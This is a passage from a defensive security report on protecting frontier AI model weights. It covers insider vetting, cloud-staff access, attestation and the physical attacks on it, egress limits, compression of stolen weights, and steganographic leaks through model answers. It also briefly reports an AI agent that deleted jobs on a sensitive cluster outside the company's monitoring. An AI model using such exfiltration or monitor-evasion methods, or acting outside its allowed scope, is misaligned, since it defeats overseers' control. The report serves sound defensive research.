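Labs have started to hire people who know how intelligence agencies recruit. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation published in November. The investigation found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and that Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

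OpenAI's head of corporate security, who joined in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A former head of the National Security Agency sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

In a filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, as Constantin reported. Background checks can catch a false identity but can't predict that someone will threaten an honest employee's family three years later, so a lab also needs to watch for changes after hiring and give staff a safe way to ask for help.

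Former intelligence officers may recognise an approach that an ordinary manager would miss, such as a well-paid consulting offer that slowly turns into requests for documents. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these officers have caught anyone, because a lab that had stopped a spy might keep it secret for the same reasons it would hide a theft.

Vetting also risks turning into suspicion of people from particular countries. In 2022 the US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, after critics accused it of treating people of Chinese origin as suspects. Similar concerns came up in the Ding case, where Chhabria remarked in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if another country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly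 excluded jurors of Chinese descent. The case is poor evidence that China's government recruits lab employees, because prosecutors failed to prove that Ding knew or intended that that government would benefit.

Nationality is a poor way to find spies. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees from one country and five of them work for that country's intelligence service, which would be an alarming number. Suspecting the whole group would still be wrong 99.5 percent of the time, and it would miss anyone from elsewhere whom the same service had bribed.

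Such suspicion could make a lab less safe. If a foreign government threatens an employee's relatives, the employee is more likely to tell the security team when they expect help. If they expect to lose their job, they may stay silent and do what the foreign government wants. A lab that limited access to people with US government security clearances would also exclude most of its foreign researchers, because clearances are normally granted only to US citizens.

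Checks on conduct avoid much of this problem. Ding had two undisclosed outside roles, moved company files to personal accounts and had a colleague scan his badge while he was abroad. Any of these would justify an investigation, whatever the employee's nationality. Google also had a rule based on location, which restricted network access for all employees who travelled to certain countries, including China.

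## Cloud providers, data centres and encryption during use

Most labs run their models on computers that belong to other companies. Anthropic, for example, rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI keeps its training files in Microsoft's cloud. The cloud company hires and supervises the people who work in its data centres, so the lab's own vetting and approval rules don't apply to them.

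Arguments about these people get confusing because "access" can mean legal control, login access or physical possession. Legal control is the right to decide what happens to the weights or the machines. Login access is the ability to read data or run commands through a machine's software. Physical possession is the ability to touch a machine, open it or carry it away.

| Who | Legal control | Login access | Physical possession |
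|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Owns the weights | Yes, on the machines it rents | Usually none |
| Cloud company's managers | Own the machines | Should have none to customers' data | Can send people in |
| Data centre technician | None | Maintenance tools only | Yes, while on shift |
| Government of the host country | Can order a search or seizure | Only with someone's help | By court order or force |

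### Could cloud staff take Claude's weights?

In 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, began arguing publicly with Anthropic staff about the company's safety policy, in which Anthropic promised to protect its weights from most non-state attackers, including corporate spies. The policy made an exception for "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined by their access to systems that process weights.

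Habryka's argument had three premises:

- Executives and data centre staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can reach machines that process Claude's weights, and could probably copy them if senior managers helped them avoid supervision.
- Some of these companies compete with Anthropic, so people there have a motive.
- Anthropic's policy either covers these people or excludes them.

Habryka thought Anthropic was probably breaking its promise if the policy covers them. If the policy excludes them, he estimated that the exception would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had expected 50 to 100.

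Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, replied that he had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. He didn't know why the policy used broader wording. On his reading, Anthropic has to stop cloud employees who can touch the machines but have no authority to use the weights. His impression was that it could, but he said the judgement wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners.

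Anthropic's side also argued that, for models at that level of ability, the main worry was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and that espionage by a big technology company added little to that danger. Habryka found this reasonable but thought the policy should state it plainly.

A reply from Anthropic's security side used Amazon as an example of a well-run cloud company. Amazon's Nitro System manages each server from separate hardware that Amazon designed. The company promises "zero operator access", meaning that nobody at Amazon is supposed to be able to read a customer's data, and no administrator account can override this restriction. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed Nitro and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

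Habryka answered that a login restriction doesn't stop someone who has unlimited time with the hardware. He thought a moderately skilled team could extract unencrypted weights from a typical rack running Claude. He also pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to resist physical attacks, which he took to mean that current ones fell short.

| Claim | How far the evidence settles it |
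|---|---|
| Anthropic has to stop cloud staff who lack authority over the weights | Settled as Karnofsky reads the policy, but the wording still allows the other reading |
| An individual Amazon employee can't log in and read the weights | Largely settled for Nitro, with no comparable review of Google or Microsoft in the exchange |
| A team alone with the hardware could extract the weights | Likely, but nobody has shown it publicly on a frontier model |
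| Executives could arrange this without anyone noticing | Open |

The claim about executives is the hardest to test. Amazon writes Nitro's software, so engineers with an executive's backing might be able to change it. A review can't rule out a conspiracy among the people who maintain the system. But Amazon's cloud business took in over $100 billion in 2024, and customers might leave if they learned that it had stolen from one of them. This gives the company a strong reason to prevent theft, though it may not deter an individual who expects to profit.

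### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing is the main technical answer to Habryka's worry, because it is supposed to keep data secret even from the people who run the machine. A typical system works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a secret into each processor. The processor derives a signing key from it, and the maker issues a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
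2. When the lab's software starts, the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, called a measurement.
3. The machine asks the lab's key server for the key to the weights. The server replies with a random number that it will accept only once, so that an attacker can't reuse an old answer.
4. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the fingerprint and a temporary public key. This signed statement is the attestation.
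5. The key server checks the signature, the certificate and the fingerprint, and checks that the maker hasn't withdrawn its trust in the chip. If everything matches, it encrypts the weights' key so that only this machine can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
6. The machine decrypts the weights. From then on the processor encrypts whatever it writes to main memory, so the cloud company's own software sees only scrambled data.

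AI models run mostly on GPUs, so the protection has to include them. A GPU that supports confidential computing has its own built-in key and produces its own attestation. Once the processor and GPU have verified each other, they encrypt the link between them, which is normally unencrypted. Nvidia's system does the same for links between GPUs in a protected group.

Jain and colleagues explain that the hardware restricts who can read the GPU's own memory but does not encrypt the weights stored there. Someone who gets around the access controls, for example by attaching probes to the memory, could read the weights.

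In the systems Jain and colleagues describe, confidential computing protects at most a single rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Links between racks need some other form of encryption, and one machine without confidential computing breaks the protection for the whole system. They report that confidential computing adds roughly 10 to 20 percent to response times and that most models run without it. If each answer also occupied the chips for that much longer, a lab with a million chips would need 100,000 to 200,000 more to serve the same users.

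Attestation also shows only that a genuine chip started a particular piece of software. The software may have flaws, and the chip could be in anyone's building. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that when a connection relies on attestation, an attacker could silently redirect it from the genuine server to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately, among others.

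### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on confidential computing: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, an attacker with physical access to a server fits a device called an interposer between the memory and the rest of the machine. The attacks targeted Intel's SGX, which protects a single program, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines.

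| Attack | Equipment cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with older DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | SGX on servers with DDR4 memory, including a key used for attestation |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP on servers with newer DDR5 memory, including attestation keys |

Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, so only a well-funded group would have attempted an attack. It now costs under $1,000, which leaves physical access to the server as the main difficulty.

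TEE.fail is the most important of the three for AI. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers took attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's or AMD's systems still trusted, then used them to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs without breaking the GPU itself. With a stolen key, an attacker can run an AI model on an unprotected machine while attesting that the machine is protected.

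The damage from a stolen signing key can spread beyond the server it came from. If a lab's key server accepts any machine with a valid signature, an attacker could extract a signing key from a server they own, use it to set up a fake machine, and request the key to the weights. A lab can make this harder by accepting requests only from specific chips on a list, located in known buildings. The attacker would then have to tamper with one of those machines.

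SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind to be beyond what the features are designed to stop. That position is defensible for a chip maker, but a lab that bought the chips to protect its weights from data centre staff may have expected them to stop such attacks.

A fix would probably need new chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to a shared weakness: the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which leaves patterns visible in the encrypted data. Changing this means redesigning the processor's encryption hardware. Tom's Hardware reported in October 2026 (*Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*) that Intel would replace SGX with TDX, but TEE.fail had already broken TDX, so the switch alone doesn't solve the problem.

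*TEE Anchor* also notes that machines in a tightly guarded data centre are harder to attack in this way. An attacker has to open a server and attach a device without being caught by guards, cameras or colleagues. But the guards work for the cloud company or its contractors, so this defence is weakest against the people Habryka was worried about.

Guarding the building doesn't stop an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) described such an attack, which extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan was released in 2021, and the result doesn't show that the attack works on newer chips.

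The attacks support Habryka's claim that people alone with the hardware could extract secrets. They don't prove it for Claude, because the researchers attacked their own machines and didn't target Nitro. But they do show that a lab using confidential computing still needs to control who enters the building.

### Proposals beyond today's hardware

In the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked ways to improve AI security. They put confidential computing fourth for importance and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. Neither was among the six projects they considered most cost-effective.

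A secure weight module would be hardware that protects weights from theft and misuse even when an attacker physically has the module. Banks already use similar devices for encryption keys. These sign and decrypt data without ever releasing the key, and some erase it if anyone tries to open the case. A weight module could take in a user's question and send out only the answer.

Weights are much harder to protect this way than keys. A key is often 32 bytes, whereas the trillion-parameter example in this report takes 2 TB and has to stay in the fast memory of several GPUs. The module would therefore have to enclose at least a whole server, remove a great deal of heat, and let engineers replace failed parts. It also couldn't stop an attacker from asking the model questions and training another model on the answers.

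CloakLM, a system by Jain and colleagues, needs no new hardware. Software normally stores a model's weights in order, in long continuous stretches of GPU memory, which makes a copy of the memory easy to interpret. CloakLM shuffles the weights into scattered places and keeps the map on the server. It also fills spare capacity on the link to the GPU with harmless traffic, which slows anyone trying to copy data over that link.

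Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters. Without CloakLM, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model from copied GPU memory in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even a 64 MB model in that time. CloakLM's extra traffic also raised the time needed to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to over eight minutes.

CloakLM caused no measurable slowdown once a model was running. Loading took about 9 seconds longer for the 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds longer for the 30-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the memory took another 1.5 to 3 seconds, and operators can repeat the shuffle occasionally while the model runs.

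The security results are less certain than the speed results. GPU memory comes in 2 MB blocks, so a 64 MB model fills 32 of them. There are about 2.6 × 10^35 ways to arrange 32 blocks, too many to try them all. But the simulated attacker simply tested one arrangement after another, and a better attacker might match blocks by statistical patterns in the numbers they contain. Jain and colleagues also simulated one of the two attacks in software instead of building the spying device. They aim only to make theft more expensive, and CloakLM gives no protection against someone who controls the server and can read the map.

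The Weight Custody Manifest is meant for a different situation, in which a customer runs a lab's model on their own machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the security company OPAQUE designed it around attestation. The customer receives encrypted weights, and a key server releases the key only to machines and software that the lab has approved. The lab can later refuse further requests. If Mistral had been able to distribute its early model this way, the customer's employee would have had much more trouble leaking it.

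OPAQUE reported that the exchange worked on an Nvidia H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence, because it runs the key server and the model's side in one ordinary program, with made-up attestation data and a placeholder key. The accompanying 91 tests check the logic of the standard, also with made-up certificates, and skip the GPU's cryptography. Passing them all shows that the code follows the standard, but doesn't show whether a real chip will keep the weights secret.

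Like any system built on attestation, the manifest can't distinguish a genuine chip from an attacker who has stolen the chip's key. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers users to the research on physical attacks.

### The NSA's warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. The NSA's new reason was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems" already in use, according to the press release reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

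The agency didn't name the discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported a joint statement in which the NSA and two other US bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The technical guidance includes instructions for operators to find and replace several methods, but no claim that anyone has broken them.

Specialists disagree about how much to read into the NSA's guidance, which asks operators to look for elliptic curves (a mathematical basis for many signatures and secure connections) other than P-384 and P-521. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concludes that the common 256-bit curves, such as P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA already preferred P-384 in earlier guidance and might have published the same list without any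 new attack.

Google's reaction gives Valsorda's reading some support. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting website certificates that depend on an authority's P-256 key. A company wouldn't normally give the web only three and a half months for such a change unless it thought the risk was serious.

The warning matters less for a stored copy of the weights than it might seem, because labs usually encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher such as AES-256, which uses the same key to lock and unlock the data. The examples on the NSA's list are all public-key methods, which use a pair of keys and are mainly used to set up connections and sign things. MTSI's *The Current State of Encryption Capabilities 2026* (2026) explains that even a quantum computer would only reduce the work of guessing an AES-256 key from 2^256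 steps to 2^128. At a trillion trillion steps a second, that would still take over ten million years.

When a lab sends weights between data centres, the two sites often use a public-key method to agree on the symmetric key that encrypts the connection. Someone who records the traffic and later breaks that method can work out the key and decrypt the recording. The NSA warns that "adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available." An encrypted 2 TB file fits on one ordinary hard drive, so keeping it for years costs almost nothing.

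Upgrading encryption later won't protect traffic that an attacker has already recorded. The recording loses value while the attacker waits to decrypt it, since a five-year-old model will probably be worth little commercially, but the model could still be dangerous if it can help someone make a weapon. Valsorda and Hurst both recommend switching connections now to a hybrid method that combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum algorithm, so that an attacker has to break both.

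Old attestation signatures reveal no secrets, but anyone who learned to forge new ones could pass off a fake machine as a genuine chip and obtain the key to the weights. This would have the same effect as TEE.fail without physical access to the data centre. Intel's server attestation has relied on P-256, the curve Valsorda is most worried about, while AMD's and Nvidia's have used P-384, which the NSA still accepts as a stopgap.

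Replacing signatures is slower than replacing key exchange, the method that sets up connections. MITRE, a US research organisation, found post-quantum key exchange already in products while signatures lagged behind, according to Ivezic (2026) in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*. Some signing happens in hardware, and Hurst warns that changing the algorithm on certain devices may mean replacing the circuit board. A lab that adds a new trusted certificate also has to stop trusting the old one, because an attacker could otherwise keep forging signatures under it.

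Many servers use a security chip called a TPM to record and sign what they load at start-up. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* (2026) describes an industry definition of a TPM that is "PQC-ready", or ready for post-quantum cryptography. When labs order servers, they can now ask for chips that meet this definition.

The replacement algorithms are also open to doubt. Days before the warning, Anthropic published AI-generated research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The research had no practical effect on current systems, but Anthropic wrote that it lowered long-term confidence in the type of lattice those standards use. The NSA left its recommendations unchanged. Labs would be wise to buy equipment that lets them change algorithms again.

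### Theft, tampering and attacks on buildings

Stealing a drive is the simplest physical attack and one of the easier to defend against. One modern drive can hold many copies of a 2 TB file, but cloud storage usually splits large files across many drives, so a thief may get only fragments. If the fragments are encrypted and the key is kept elsewhere, the thief cannot read them. Drives also leave data centres legitimately when they fail, so a lab needs to know whether its cloud company destroys them on site.

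A running server is a better target, because it has already decrypted the weights. Nvidia's B300 GPUs have 288 GB of memory each, so a server with eight of them has about 2.3 TB, enough for the whole trillion-parameter model. An attacker would therefore need access to only one machine, but carrying it away would not be enough, because its memory loses the weights soon after the power goes off. The more serious threat is someone who can work on the server while it is running.

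Guards at a data centre can't prevent tampering that happens before a server is delivered. Servers pass through factories, warehouses and repair shops, where someone could add a device or replace a part. Attestation confirms that the processor is genuine, but doesn't check every component around it. TEE.fail demonstrates an attack that uses a device outside the processor.

Inspections help, but random checks rarely find a single bad machine. If an attacker has tampered with one server in a delivery of 10,000, opening 100 at random gives a 1 percent chance of finding it. A lab can do better by buying through a supplier that the attacker can't predict, having equipment sealed before it leaves the factory, and inspecting every machine that will hold unencrypted weights. Inspecting all of those machines is practical only if the lab limits their number.

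An armed attack on a data centre threatens availability more than secrecy. A missile or a fire can destroy chips that take months to replace, and could interrupt a training run for as long. The model survives if the lab has a copy in another region. RAND counted armed break-ins among the methods that are feasible mainly for states. Forcing entry also alerts the lab, which then has a chance to cut the power or cancel the encryption keys.

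A government that controls the territory has more time than other attackers, because it can order guards to leave, detain staff or take over the building, whatever the lab's contract with the cloud company promises. A lab that runs models abroad can prepare by keeping the key server in another country and requiring machines to renew their keys often. If contact stops, the machines can't restart the model. Weights already in a GPU's memory would remain there, so the machines also need to erase them automatically when a renewal fails. A long network failure would then shut down the service too, so the lab has to decide how many minutes to wait before erasing.

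## Copying the weights out: file size, bandwidth and compression

A thief who breaks into a server that holds a frontier model still has to get the weights out of the building, and anyone who can't walk out with a drive has to send them over a network. The trillion-parameter example model has 2 TB of weights, far more data than the emails, passwords or source code that hackers usually take. The time needed depends on three numbers:

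time = file size ÷ (compression factor × unnoticed daily volume)

The unnoticed daily volume is how much data the attacker can send out each day without anyone noticing. At 50 GB a day, copying out the full 2 TB file takes 40 days. If the attacker first compresses the file 16-fold, to 125 GB, it takes 2.5 days.

Attackers can copy out much more than 50 GB without being noticed. If the higher estimate of the Mercor breach's size is right, copying out 2 TB at the same speed would take three days without compression.

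### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. In 2024, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, made an early case for using one to protect weights. Redwood pointed out that an attacker who controls every computer in a data centre still can't send out more data than its cables can carry. It suggested using cables that are physically incapable of high upload speeds, with several independent devices counting the data that passes through them.

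Redwood's post estimated about a 25 percent chance that limiting uploads and compressing the model's answers could cheaply stop all theft except physical theft, and a 60 percent chance that these measures would at least be a useful line of defence.

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called them "preliminary" and more experimental than its other new controls. The company hoped to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. The limits were also useful immediately, because setting them forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems. It saw them as preparation for a possible later move to networks with no outside connection.

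In February 2026, Anthropic listed egress limits first among its main controls for protecting weights. The limits were still on the list in its August report, but rud.is notes that the public version hides caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic's descriptions also don't state the limits in gigabytes per day, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

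A low limit on outbound data suits a training cluster, because most data flows in and researchers mainly need to get progress reports and test results out. Checkpoints are the exception, so the storage that receives them has to be inside the limited network too. The finished weights also have to reach the machines that serve users, and Redwood suggested carrying them there physically so that the network limit can stay very low.

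At RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, sending out 2 TB would take about 570 years, or 36 years after 16-fold compression. A limit this low works without an alarm because the model would be worthless long before the thief had all of it.

The physical limit in the SL5 draft rests on the same reasoning. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the protected zone, and say that a lab needs other controls if the model isn't that large. To keep the outputs small, a lab can run data-heavy programs inside the zone, remove the model's written reasoning from its answers, and send out only summaries of results.

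### Why a public service is harder to protect

A service that produces one trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 4 TB of text daily, twice the size of the example model's weights. Any limit on outbound traffic that lets the service work would therefore also leave enough capacity to steal the weights. An attacker who could use 1 percent of the traffic could copy out the full file in 50 days, or the compressed file in about three.

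Redwood's 2024 estimates were more favourable to the defender. Redwood imagined a future GPT-6, with 100 TB of compressed weights, writing a short book for every person on Earth, and calculated that the books might compress to 10 TB. The 100 TB figure now looks high. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but all of Kimi K3 fits in 1.56 TB.

Training is also hard to separate from serving users when the same chips do both, as some of Anthropic's do. A lab would have to change the limit whenever the chips switched between the two, or accept the looser limit all the time.

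The lab could set a lower limit on outgoing traffic by compressing the answers and having its outer servers unpack them before they reach the user. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to compress chat text to about 1.5 bits per token. At that rate, the service's 4 TB a day would shrink to about 190 GB, so the limit could be about 20 times lower. But a thief can compress the weights too, and at 125 GB they would still fit into one day's traffic.

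They also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model outside the protected network writes an answer, then improves it by asking a large model inside the network ten yes-or-no questions. Only the ten one-bit replies have to leave the network. The researchers used Anthropic's Haiku as the small model and Opus as the large one, and looked at problems that Haiku got wrong and at least one stronger model got right. With Opus's help, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these problems on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

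Those figures overstate how well the method works. Opus had access to the correct answers, which it wouldn't have in real use. Haiku often did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, and on a mathematics competition it did better that way. Users paying for the large model would probably notice the difference.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a way to detect this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

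A language model uses random numbers to choose among likely next tokens. If the lab records the seed that generates those numbers, a separate server can repeat the calculation and check which token the model should have chosen. Rounding differences between runs leave only about 2 percent of tokens uncertain. An attacker hiding data in the model's output mostly has to use those tokens, because a change to any other token looks suspicious.

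Rinberg and colleagues limited the data that could be hidden in the answers of a 30-billion-parameter model to less than 0.5 percent of what the answers could otherwise carry. They estimated that stealing a 1 TB model through its answers would then take over 200 days instead of about one. The lab needs to check only a random sample of answers, and checking an answer takes much less computing than generating it.

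On the trillion-token service, 0.5 percent of the traffic is 20 GB a day. Copying out the 2 TB file at that rate would take 100 days, and the compressed file about six, so compression can undo most of the benefit. The method also depends on a checking server and logs that the attacker hasn't broken into, and on the attacker not knowing which answers the lab will check.

### How far weights can shrink

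The 16-fold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but rarely beyond about four-fold, because the compressed model still has to work well and run fast. A thief can compress the model further, even if it then works badly, and retrain it after the theft to repair the damage.

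Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models, Qwen2-1.5B (about 1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen2-7B (about 7 billion). The table gives their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores about 25 percent. The compression factors assume that the original models stored each parameter in 16 bits.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Original score | Score after repair |
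|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The main result is that the smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, though 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14. The model also became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the multiple-choice score understates the damage.

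The larger model lost 22 points at 11-fold compression. It was also retrained on only 50 million tokens, compared with one billion for the smaller model, so it isn't clear whether the compression or the limited retraining caused the loss.

Repairing a model costs far less than training it. One billion tokens is about 0.01 percent of the data used to train Qwen2. If a similar share were enough for a model that cost $200 million to train, the repair would cost around $30,000. The same retraining applied to random numbers produced a model that only guessed, so the recovered ability came from the stolen weights. It is less clear that a short repair would restore the skills a frontier model learns in later training, such as carrying out long programming tasks.

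Brown and colleagues also suggest that much larger models might compress 100-fold or more. They base this on Llama-3-70B, whose numbers changed little under extreme compression, but didn't test whether the compressed model still worked. The evidence for 14-fold compression is much better, though it comes from only one small model.

A lab may already have compressed its weights, which leaves a thief less to gain by compressing them further. Kimi K3 uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would make it only about four times smaller.

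### The chance of getting away with it

Brown and colleagues combine the time formula with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is p and the theft takes T days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Their example is a 3.6 TB model, roughly based on GPT-4. They assume the thief controls up to 200,000 user accounts, can hide data in up to a tenth of what those accounts receive, and has a 0.1 percent chance of being caught each day.

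The table applies the formula to those upper limits. It shows how long the theft takes and how likely it is to succeed.

| What the service sends users | Hidden data per day | Full file | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.6 GB | 6,000 days, 0.2% | 188 days, 83% |
| Text and images | 31 GB | 118 days, 89% | 4 days, over 99% |
| Text, images and voice | 607 GB | 6 days, 99% | 4.5 hours, over 99% |

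Image and audio outputs matter as much as compression because they give a thief far more data in which to hide stolen weights. A lab can reduce this risk by generating images and audio on separate servers, so that only text leaves the machines that hold the language model's weights.

The success rates depend heavily on the 0.1 percent, which is a guess that favors the thief. The model also keeps the chance of detection the same however much data the thief sends, and it ignores the computing needed to compress the weights on the lab's own servers, which might attract attention. Brown and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The table is more useful for comparing services than for predicting whether a real theft would succeed.

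### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues then tested three defences that change the weights themselves.

One defense is to make the weights harder to compress. In one experiment, extra training made a small Qwen model's weights harder to predict from one another. A thief would then need to copy about 3 to 10 percent more data to get the same accuracy, which would lengthen a 2.5-day theft to at most 2.75 days.

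Another defence keeps changing the weights while the model runs. Many different sets of weights produce the same answers, so a server can switch between them regularly, and pieces stolen at different times won't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could easily undo this for a single layer of a model. Recovering a whole model was much harder in their tests, so the defence may still slow a thief down, but a lab shouldn't rely on it.

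Forensic watermarks, which record when and where a particular copy of the weights was in use, worked best. Adding one took a tenth of a second on a single GPU, and the whole mark was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

The watermark can help a lab find the server a stolen model came from, but the lab first has to obtain the thief's file, which is unlikely if a state runs the model in secret. Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the watermark. Their own method for repairing compressed weights uses over 800 times as much training as the watermark test, so the repair might erase the watermark even if the thief doesn't know it is there.

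### Time for the alarm to work

On a public service, an egress limit mainly slows a theft down, which helps only if someone notices the theft and stops it. With a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, a 40-day theft succeeds 96 percent of the time, so slowing the thief down achieves almost nothing. With a 5 percent chance each day, it succeeds only 13 percent of the time, but compressing the weights so that the theft takes 2.5 days raises that to 88 percent.

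The response also has to be fast. A 2.5-day theft that starts on Friday evening is over by Monday morning. The security team may act too late if it needs a senior manager's approval to cut off a service that earns millions of dollars a day. A lab can decide in advance who may cut off the service, and practise doing it.

Monitoring can also have gaps where it matters most. According to rud.is, an AI agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring of AI use didn't cover the agent. Staff found out only because the jobs were gone, a clue that copying weights would not leave.

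An attacker who copies the weights slowly can stay below almost any alarm threshold on a busy service. Spread over a year, 125 GB is about 340 MB a day, less than 0.01 percent of the trillion-token service's traffic. The stolen model would be a year old by the time the copy was complete, but it could still be dangerous.

Attackers can also split the file among many servers. With 10,000 servers, each has to send only 12.5 MB of the compressed weights. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined a leak of 128 bytes, about 20 words of text, in every user session. At a billion sessions a month, that adds up to 128 GB, enough for the compressed file. A lab has to count outgoing data across all its servers and sites, because a limit on each machine would not stop such a leak.

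The count also has to include every route by which data can leave. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the internet during security tests because of a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. No weights were stolen, but a limit on known connections doesn't restrict data sent over an unknown one or stop someone from carrying out a drive.

An attacker might not need to take the weights. Redwood pointed out that hackers who control a lab's servers could run the model there, on the lab's own chips and without the usual monitoring, and send out only the answers. They would lose access to the model when the lab found them, but until then they could get answers out easily, since a few pages of instructions for a cyberattack would pass under any egress limit.

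## State hackers and AI-run attacks

Copying a model out at a few hundred megabytes a day for a year suits an attacker who can wait. A criminal gang usually wants its money sooner, but a state can keep a team on one target for years. States have other advantages that criminals mostly lack:

- They can collect zero-days and save them for important targets, because each use risks revealing the flaw.
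- They can recruit a lab's employees or get their own agents hired.
- They can tamper with equipment and software before a supplier delivers it.
- They have legal power over companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Since 2021, Chinese rules have also required companies to report new flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, which may give state hackers early notice of them.

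A state attacker is a government agency, or a group working for one, that can draw on these advantages. Public cases show that states often manage with much less.

### The Microsoft signing key, 2023

In May 2023, hackers began reading the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks. The board identified the hackers as Storm-0558, a group linked to China.

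Microsoft's sign-in system uses secret keys to sign access tokens, and other services accept a token if its signature is valid. Storm-0558 had a 2016 signing key, so it could make its own tokens without anyone's password. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw that Microsoft didn't know about let the group use it to open business and government mailboxes too. As a result, the group could access almost any account in Microsoft's Exchange Online email service.

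The group used this power sparingly, in Microsoft's view to reduce the risk of detection. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department found the intrusion in June, before Microsoft did. The department had paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox access, which few other victims had, and had written its own alert for unusual activity.

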